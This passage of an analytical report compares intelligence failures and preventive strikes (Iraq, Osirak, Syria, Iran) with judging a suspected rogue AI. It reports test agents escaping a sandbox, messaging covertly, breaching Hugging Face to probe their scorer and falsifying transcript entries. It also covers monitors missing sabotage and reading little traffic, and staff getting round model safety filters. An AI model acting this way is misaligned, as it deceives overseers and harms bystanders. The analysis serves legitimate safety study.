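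On March 7, less than two weeks before the invasion, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq was cooperating more actively, but that questions remained and he needed months to finish. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the atomic energy agency, reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. His inspectors had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger documents were forgeries.

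These findings made so little difference partly because the Security Council had required Iraq to account for its old weapons, so an empty warehouse did not show that it had complied. Blix could not confirm that Iraq had destroyed all of its anthrax and nerve agent, and Iraq lacked the records to prove it. Analysts also tended to read failed searches as evidence of skillful hiding. A CIA memorandum had already cited "years of fruitless searches" by earlier inspectors as an indication that the mobile laboratories were well hidden. Butler was surprised that British officials did not reconsider their intelligence as the negative results accumulated.

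The military timetable also mattered, since American and British troops were already waiting in the Gulf. Chilcot concluded that Saddam posed no imminent threat in March 2003, that containment could have continued for some time, and that most of the Security Council wanted inspections to go on. The invasion would therefore have failed the Caroline test even if the weapons had existed. The Bush administration's 2002 security strategy had already proposed a looser test.

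### Overconfidence and political pressure

The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the analysts' central inference was plausible and that their worst fault was excessive certainty. Given Iraq's history, the simplest explanation of its behavior was that it still had weapons. Better analysts would have noticed and said how much their case depended on that explanation rather than on direct evidence, but they would probably still have thought that Iraq had at least some of the weapons. If Jervis is right, careful procedures could have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

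Others put more weight on political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes that the agencies' judgments shifted abruptly in October 2002, which suggests, but does not prove, undue influence. Paul Pillar, the senior US intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, argued in a 2006 essay that the administration had already decided on war and used intelligence mainly to justify it. He thought analysts could tell which conclusions would be welcome without being given orders.

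The WMD Commission found no analyst who had changed a judgment because of political pressure. Jervis also doubts that pressure was the main cause, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war made similar mistakes. American analysts resisted claims of a close alliance between Saddam and al-Qaeda, even though officials pressed them hard. But Jervis accepts that the political atmosphere discouraged doubt and encouraged excessive certainty.

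Neither American inquiry could settle whether policymakers had pressured intelligence analysts. The WMD Commission wrote that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used" the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence postponed its study of officials' public statements, and the White House refused to give it the president's daily intelligence briefs. Carafano's *The Senate Intelligence Report* (2004) stresses that the committee offered no evidence of political influence on the analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) replied to the WMD Commission that nobody could yet tell whether the White House had pushed the agencies too little or too much.

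The two explanations mostly apply to different decisions. Overconfidence better explains why analysts believed Iraq had the weapons, since even Iraqi generals believed it. Politics better explains why nobody reconsidered in March 2003, when the inspectors' results gave them good reason to. A protective AI might be free of career worries, but its owners could still want a particular answer, and better analysis would not help much if they had already decided to strike.

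### What the war cost

*Blood and Treasure* (2023), by the political scientist Neta Crawford for Brown University's Costs of War project, estimates that fighting killed 550,000 to 580,000 people in Iraq and Syria in the 20 years after the invasion, roughly 300,000 of them in Iraq. Several times as many may have died from indirect causes such as disease. Crawford puts the cost to the United States at about $2.9 trillion, including care for veterans until 2050. These totals include the later war against the Islamic State, which had causes besides the invasion.

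Before the war, the White House budget director had suggested it would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, far below Crawford's figures. The error matters because, in the bargaining model, a strike makes sense only if the expected shift in power exceeds the costs of conflict. Debs and Monteiro argue that the invasion can be explained without misperception, because a rational state may attack when unsure whether a rival is arming. But a state that expects a cheap war will attack on much weaker evidence than one that expects an expensive war.

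### Errors that a decision procedure would have to catch

A procedure for judging suspected AIs would first have to count independent sources instead of reports. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 percent chance that a suspect has a hidden laboratory, and that any given report is three times as likely if the laboratory exists. Four independent reports would raise the probability to 90 percent. If all four came from the same person, they would raise it only to 25 percent. The president's daily briefs on Iraq made it easy to mistake repetition for confirmation, because they repeated items from one source. Allied intelligence services can also mislead each other by exchanging reports without naming the source. Anyone who wants to use a report against a suspected AI should be able to trace it to its origin, and whoever withdraws a report should have to notify everyone who relied on it.

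Investigators would also have to count an empty search in the suspect's favor. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that weapons exist, and that each round of inspection has a 40 percent chance of finding them if they do. One empty round should lower their confidence to 84 percent, and five independent ones to 41 percent. Their confidence should stay at 90 percent only if they believe the suspect can hide everything from every search. That may occasionally be true, particularly of a capable AI, whose monitors may miss a great deal. But investigators should estimate the chance of detection before they search. Otherwise they can explain away any empty search by deciding afterwards that the weapons were better hidden than they had thought.

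Most importantly, nobody in 2002 had named a realistic finding that would count as evidence of innocence. The CIA's nuclear analysts later said that only specific information from a well-placed, reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Very few Iraqis knew the truth, and the agencies had no access to any of them. If the American government had decided in October to reconsider if the tubes matched Iraq's declared rockets, searches found no mobile laboratories and Iraq scrapped its illegal missiles, it would have had to reconsider by early March 2003.

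Humans who find the suspicious chip order can make such a list on the first day. They might agree to clear the capped system if the cloud company identifies a real customer for the chips, or if someone else turns out to have been using the account. They should not demand that the system prove it has no secret plan, because even an innocent system could not do that.

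## What past preventive strikes achieved

The 2003 invasion of Iraq targeted weapons that did not exist, so it is weak evidence about whether a first strike works when the threat is real. Other attackers have had better grounds for their fears, and most of them bombed nuclear programs. In several cases, inspectors, historians or the target's own scientists have since explained what the target was building and what it did after the attack.

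Preemptive strikes provide very little evidence because states almost never carry them out. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars between states in a century that began because one side expected an imminent attack, according to an essay from the Carnegie Council. They were the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. The essay's explanation is that rivals can rarely tell whether the other side is mobilizing to attack or to defend itself. Leaders also worry about looking like the aggressor. On the morning of October 6, 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were likely to attack that day, but she decided not to strike first, partly because she feared losing American support.

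The 1967 war is the usual example of successful preemption. In May Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved troops into Sinai, expelled the UN peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On June 5 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and Israel won the war in six days. It is much less certain that Egypt was about to attack. Egyptian commanders had prepared an air attack for late May, but Nasser called it off. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff during the war, said in 1968 that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. The CIA had advised President Johnson in May that Israel could defend itself on every front at once. If Israel had waited, it would probably have lost many more aircraft and lives, but perhaps not the war. The victory did not settle the conflict, since Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973 to recover the land they had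 lost.

### Osirak, 1981

Supporters of preventive strikes most often cite Israel's raid on Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq. On June 7, 1981, eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun to operate. Saddam Hussein had called its purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Ten years after the raid, Iraq still had no bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years.

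In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Reiter rejects this account, partly because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Iraq had wanted a type that could produce enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France would not supply it. The table compares estimates for the reactor Iraq did get. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, even with an advanced design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

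| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA, in 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

The Congressional Research Service thought building a single bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years. Israel's estimate was the most alarming of the five when it carried out the strike.

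All these estimates assume that Iraq could have made plutonium without interference. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have needed extra fuel, which France could have stopped supplying.

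Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could invent reasons to keep inspectors out, as it had for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid on the site. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His answer is fairly convincing for this reactor, because Iraq could not run it without foreigners.

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their facilities. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. By August 1990, Iraq had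 one working centrifuge, and Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Jeremy Tamsett, who in Reiter's view defends the raid most carefully, emphasizes that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved much harder to make. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. Iraq also had unsolved problems with the bomb's design, such as the explosives that compress its core, so it probably would not have had a working weapon by 1991 even without the raid.

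Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor only had to delay Iraq's nuclear program until the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections ended it. A delay is valuable if something else may stop the threat in the meantime. If the chance of that is 5 percent a year, it is 23 percent over a five-year delay and 54 percent over a 15-year delay. But nobody in 1981 could have known that Saddam would invade Kuwait. The delay is also shorter if the target responds by working harder.

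Using newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical path, as Tamsett argues, but also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. A decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Reiter thinks Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid, since he had ordered his scientists in 1979 to build one. Even on Reiter's account, the raid led Iraq to replace a reactor where many foreigners could see the work with a larger program that had no foreign witnesses.

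### Syria and the wider record

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to attack it because American intelligence, though confident that it was a reactor, had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared away the ruins. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been one, and nobody has shown that Syria tried to build another.

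Israel's strike on Syria's reactor may have worked better than the one on Osirak because Syria depended heavily on a foreign supplier and had few experts of its own. The reactor was also of a type well suited to making plutonium, and no inspectors were watching it. Israel stayed silent about the raid for more than ten years, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid retaliating without publicly backing down. But the civil war that broke out in Syria in 2011 might have ended the project anyway.

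An essay on the History News Network calls both the 1981 and the 2007 strikes "undoubtedly wise". *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, is more cautious. It finds that carefully targeted attacks may halt a program for a time, but that a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts. Attacks can also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. These findings fit both cases fairly well, since Iraq had the scientists to start again and Syria apparently did not.

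In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programs since 1941, including Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr. Many took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, so they are weak evidence of how a country at peace would respond to being bombed. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, concludes that preventive attacks have generally failed to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

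*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, statistically analyzes every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policies differed sharply, and when the target was highly autocratic. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers in the way earlier scholars had supposed. States accepted serious consequences when they believed that a particular country might use nuclear weapons. A frightened government may therefore be willing to strike even when the strike is unlikely to work.

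### Iran since June 2025

The strikes on Iran tested preventive bombing against a far more advanced program. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran had sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted unusually thorough inspections. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in his first term, which freed Iran to make highly enriched uranium and abandon the additional inspections (Bunn, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, 2026). By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That level is close to weapons grade, and the stockpile was enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further.

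On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Israel attacked the next day. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* adds that inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and had reported no diversion of uranium there. Iran had breached its agreement before the strike, but nobody had publicly shown that it was close to attacking or even to having a bomb.

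Israel had no bombs that could reach Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain, so the United States struck it on June 22, along with Natanz and Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that an early report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at "maybe a few months", while Trump insisted that the program was "obliterated". Five months later, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found that the bombing had largely destroyed all three sites and that little had happened there since. The agency's estimate and the institute's findings can both be accurate, because Iran could lose its enrichment plants and still keep its uranium, which takes up little space and could be enriched further in a much smaller plant.

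Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September it agreed on new inspection procedures, but it ended that agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that continuing threats made normal inspections impossible.

Israel and the United States attacked again on February 28, two days after a round of negotiations in Geneva. Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Testimony from Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, did not support that timeline. She wrote that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the previous June (Time, 2026), but in her spoken testimony she said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to restore its program (Al-Monitor,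 2026).

The second campaign has done more damage. Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, describes a think tank's assessment that the strikes destroyed critical facilities and killed people central to Iran's weapons work. The table compares the situation before the first strikes with what outsiders knew by late 2026.

| | Before June 13, 2025 | By November 2026 |
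|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Three known to be operating | All three destroyed or badly damaged |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg, nearly all of it verified | Unaccounted for |
| Inspections | Regular access to Natanz and Fordow | Only at the Bushehr power plant |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on June 12, with a visit planned for June 13 | Exact location and contents unknown |

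The Isfahan entry shows most plainly how a strike can destroy evidence. The IAEA canceled its visit to the plant because the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still could not say whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies have accused Iran of "stonewalling". But the agency lost track of the uranium because of both the attacks and Iran's refusal to let inspections resume.

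Experts disagree about how long the strikes have delayed Iran's nuclear program. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that by August 2026 satellite images showed no renewed enrichment and no attempt to recover the uranium, much of which probably lies buried at Isfahan. Iran may be unable to restart, or it may be waiting until fewer people are watching. The physicist James Acton thought it could build a bomb in less than a year. The Arms Control Association estimated that it could enrich enough uranium for one within weeks if it recovered its stockpile and about 100 advanced centrifuges.

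The effect on Iran's intentions may matter more in the long run. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July American intelligence analysts expected further strikes not to soften that position. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that the Iranian government might see a growing case for building a bomb. On December 7, the head of Iran's nuclear program said that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged sites, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). The Iranian state owns Press TV and has reason to exaggerate its resilience, but strikes cannot easily remove expertise that thousands of people share.

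A twelve-day campaign against Iran was supposed to end the danger, but a much larger war began just over eight months later. Its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Negotiators signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes stalled talks, an American naval blockade and continuing strikes in December. If a strike only delays a threat, the attacker may have to repeat it, so losses from the first attack are a poor estimate of the policy's total toll.

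### China and the missing comparison

The United States considered a similar strike on China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964 and decided against it. President Kennedy feared that Mao Zedong would be reckless with nuclear weapons, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the program, but Khrushchev was not interested. A 1964 State Department study argued that a nuclear China would still be too weak to risk war with the United States, and that an attack would do serious political harm while delaying the program only for a limited time. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked attack, and on October 16 China tested its first bomb.

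American analysts had expected China to use plutonium, but its first bomb contained enriched uranium. An attack planned around plutonium might have missed that material. China has never used a nuclear weapon in war, and by the early 1970s the United States was courting it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The restraint had harmful consequences, since China later helped Pakistan build a bomb, but the particular disaster Kennedy feared has not happened.

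China's case is unusual because the threat was left to develop and historians can see what it became. When a state does strike, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Suppose states strike ten nuclear programs and two still produce a weapon. If three would have succeeded without the strikes, the strikes stopped one program. If nine would have, they stopped seven. In both cases, historians would see eight programs that were struck and never produced a weapon.

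Comparing bombed nuclear programs with spared ones gives a biased measure of whether bombing works, because attackers don't choose targets at random. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attackers choose the states they fear most. Those states may also be the most determined, in which case bombing will look less effective than it is. Attackers also prefer targets they can destroy, such as Syria's single reactor, which makes bombing look more effective than it is. With so few cases, no one can say how far these biases cancel out.

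### Software that can copy itself

Bombing delays a nuclear program by destroying things that take years to replace, such as reactors and centrifuges. Replacing an AI's weights takes only as long as copying them. If one complete copy survives with the system's memory, it keeps all of the system's expertise and needs only chips to run on. Destroying most of the copies therefore achieves much less than destroying most of a country's centrifuges. If a system has ten hidden copies and a protective AI has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all ten is about 60 percent. With 50 copies, its chance of finding them all is about 8 percent.

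Chips are more like nuclear equipment because they are scarce, hard to make, and controlled by a few suppliers. If the cloud company holds the suspicious order, it does roughly what France could have done by withholding fuel from Osirak, without destroying anything. But the delay could be far shorter if the system can rent or steal computing power elsewhere. At the 5 percent yearly chance used for Iraq, a one-week delay gives only a 0.1 percent chance that something else will remove the threat. Humans would have to use the week themselves, for example to trace the payment or secure other data centers.

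Targets also learn from strikes on others. After the 1981 strike, several governments, including Iran's, spent years dispersing and hiding their nuclear facilities. A capped AI that learned of a strike on another system might copy itself elsewhere within hours. The first strike against an AI may therefore be more likely to succeed than any later one, and its success would be a poor guide to how well the next would work.

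Unlike Iran, an AI paused on accessible machines cannot shut inspectors out. If the data center's owners keep its weights and memory, they can also gather some evidence of what it would have done if it had not been stopped. They could run the stored system on an isolated machine, offer it the chips it seemed to want and watch what it does. A capable system might recognize the test and behave well, so good behavior would be weaker evidence than an attempt to disable the monitors. Humans who deleted the system could not run this test, just as no government could rerun history to see what Iraq or Syria would have done without the strikes.

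## What evidence can show about an AI's intentions

Humans who find the suspicious chip order need to know four things about the capped system, and good evidence for one may be worthless for another. Capability is what the system could do with the extra chips. Preparation is any step toward a breach, such as paying for them. Intent is whether the system means to commit the breach. Responsibility is whether this system placed the order or another AI or a person was using its account. The order is decent evidence that somebody is preparing something, but weak evidence of intent. American analysts inferred intent too quickly in 2002, when they knew that aluminum tubes could be used in centrifuges and concluded that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

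The table gives a rough judgment of what each kind of evidence is good for.

| Evidence | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chips, payments and network traffic | Capability, preparation and responsibility | An innocent purpose can leave the same records |
| Behavior, in normal use or in tests | Capability | Different motives can produce the same act |
| Written reasoning | Intent and preparation | A model may act for reasons it does not write down |
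| Internal workings of the model | Intent, in principle | The tools are immature, and investigators need the model's weights |

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

The best-documented attempt to answer these questions about real AI agents followed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it did not plan to release, on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Agents running on the two models left the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

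| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| June 27 | An OpenAI security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server | It took the server offline and resumed testing on July 7 |
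| July 13–16 | Hugging Face detected an intrusion by AI agents | It shut them out and published a notice, without knowing which model they used |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned of the notice | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff began stopping ExploitGym but saw no link to Hugging Face |
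| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared notes and found the link |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach, and four from Hugging Face's notice, to learn that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when Hugging Face replied that the stolen credentials no longer worked. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face supplied the decisive clue.

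OpenAI had strong evidence of preparation by July 5, but the leaders of its incident response did not realize how much its agents were communicating, and the company treated the episode as a security flaw to patch. This was the reverse of the Iraq error, because the signs of danger were real and people discounted them. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what to look for. Staff would also have had to respond to the alert better than they did on June 27.

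Hugging Face uses language models to help sort its security alerts, and a pattern among those alerts exposed the intrusion. Its staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and used AI agents to finish in hours what would usually take days. A protective AI may likewise have to handle dangerous material that ordinary safety rules forbid.

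### Finding the responsible system

Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail before it knew who was responsible. In its notice, the company considered two possible sources, a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving and an unrestricted model that someone had downloaded. It did not consider the true source, a developer's own safety test. American intelligence agencies had similarly failed to consider seriously that Iraq might have destroyed its weapons.

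The agents also worked through accounts and machines belonging to people who had no part in the attack. A protective AI that struck back at the apparent source could have hit a bystander's application. Even the more careful reports of the incident needed correcting. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on July 30 Hugging Face revised its statements about third parties and clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had not taken part in OpenAI's test.

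*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played senior members of the U.S. National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to recommend a response to the president. They wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, which made rapid attribution a key need. Many also thought that if a rogue AI had caused the attack, it might already have spread too far for an effective response. The exercise suggests that a government could be certain it was under attack and still not know how to respond, but a simulation cannot establish how well real attribution would work.

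Identifying the model behind an attack does not show what each agent running on it intended. After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators estimated that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and at least one recognized it as malicious and stayed out. Agents on the same model shared the same weights, so punishing the model would also have punished the agent that refused.

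### Rival readings of the motive

OpenAI's first statement said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, later examined the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, many of which were impossible. But they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not earned, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scorer did not actually read transcripts, and nobody could have inferred from the break-in alone that the agents were trying to fool such a check.

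Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail.

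Experts disagreed about whether to call this going rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who says it was not, because the system had been given a task and cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behavior far outside what the developer intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. Neither thinks the agents acted out of malice toward Hugging Face, and much of the dispute is therefore about how to define "rogue". The agents qualify under Vermeer's definition of a rogue AI, which requires a loss of control and behavior that nobody intended.

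Agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds, so Woodward goes too far in suggesting that the system simply did what it was asked. One agent reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried.

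A system's motive matters to a protective AI because it helps predict what the system will do next. If the agents wanted only a high score, ending the test would remove their reason to attack. OpenAI roughly holds that this was their motive, and calls the incident reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. The agents' written reasoning mostly supports this view. But many agents also wanted access that might be useful later, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Either would have been hard to predict from the agents' assigned task alone.

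Training records provide evidence about an AI's motives that spies could not gather about a head of state. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found cases in which agents had earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Both habits became more common as training went on. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers study the "motives" behind the worst ones and how training produced them. Such records can explain a habit, but they are a weaker guide to what a system would do with an opportunity it never had in training.

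### How far to trust reasoning, behavior and internal study

Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of intent now available, because many models work through a problem in words before they act. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, mentions research, including work at Anthropic, that found this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Such training addresses one cause of misleading reasoning, but a model may also leave out a motive without having learned to hide it.

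The agents in the Hugging Face breach disguised their actions more than their reasoning. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, such as an agent appearing to run one command while running another. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious experiments, though they could not rule out subtler ones. In their reasoning, the agents explained these experiments as attempts to fool the scorer, not people. An investigator who saw only the false entries might well have concluded that the agents were hiding from humans. Foreign analysts similarly misread Saddam Hussein's evasions, some of which he aimed at Iran.

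Behavior is better evidence of capability than of intent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) was a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to Forkast, it found that the agents had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small deployments of their own without permission, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. At least 16 percent of the agents' successes on the hardest tasks involved cheating. Testers can measure means and opportunity by giving an agent a task and watching how far it gets. Such tests could reduce the information failures that Goldstein lists among the causes of war. The claim about motive is less secure, because an agent that cheats on a task may not want to deploy itself without permission.

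A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs—But Only With Human Help* (2026) cites an international report that documented this. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that test awareness only partly undermines its assessments. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi objects that test awareness would undermine them most if the model were dangerous. This objection is strong because a model with a harmful plan has good reason to behave well until the test ends, while a harmless model has nothing to conceal, so its results barely change.

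Studying a model's internals might get around this problem by revealing a plan the model never puts into words. Anthropic's definition of misalignment covers harmful reasoning that leaves no visible trace, and it refers to interpretability tools "that may not currently exist". Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 using internal study, simulated scenarios and monitoring of real use, and found no sign of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", according to the newsletter SavvyMonk. Because the tools are immature, this is only modest evidence that no such goals exist. Internal study also requires the model's weights, which investigators may not have if the model belongs to a foreign company or has escaped.

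### Missed sabotage and missing records

In simulations, monitors missed less than a fifth of sabotage attempts according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, but at least half in Anthropic's tests of its monitoring for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still argued that the model posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions. Engineers write the simulated attacks, so the results apply to real sabotage only to the extent that it resembles those attacks. A system that knew how the monitor worked would probably be harder to catch.

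Monitoring also misses attacks in traffic that the monitors do not read. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's monitors read a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. If an attack there left 100 separate records and the monitor sampled at random, it would have an 18 percent chance of reading at least one of them. Separately, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. As thezvi points out, the company did not notice until it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's breach.

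Without a record, investigators may learn nothing about intent even from a confirmed act. An agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff discovered the agent only because of the damage. The company believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because it was not monitoring the agent. In the computing case, an agreement that required the capped system to keep full logs would protect the system as well as the humans, since an innocent system could use the logs to explain itself.

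### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if few systems are guilty. Suppose that 1 system in 1,000 is planning a breach, and that a detector catches 80 percent of those systems but also flags 1 percent of innocent ones. If g is the share of guilty systems, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged system is guilty is:

gd / (gd + (1 − g)f) = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999) ≈ 7.4%

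Among 100,000 systems, the detector flags 80 of the 100 guilty ones and 999 innocent ones. More than nine in ten flags are therefore false, although the detector wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent systems. It misses the other 20 guilty systems, so an unflagged system has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being guilty, down from 1 in 1,000 before the test.

A second alarm can be far more informative than the first, but only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. The table assumes that both detectors have the same overall error rates.

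| Second detector | Guilty systems flagged by both | Innocent systems flagged by both | Chance that a system flagged by both is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 64 | 10 | 86% |
| Repeats half of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its correct ones | 72 | 500 | 13% |
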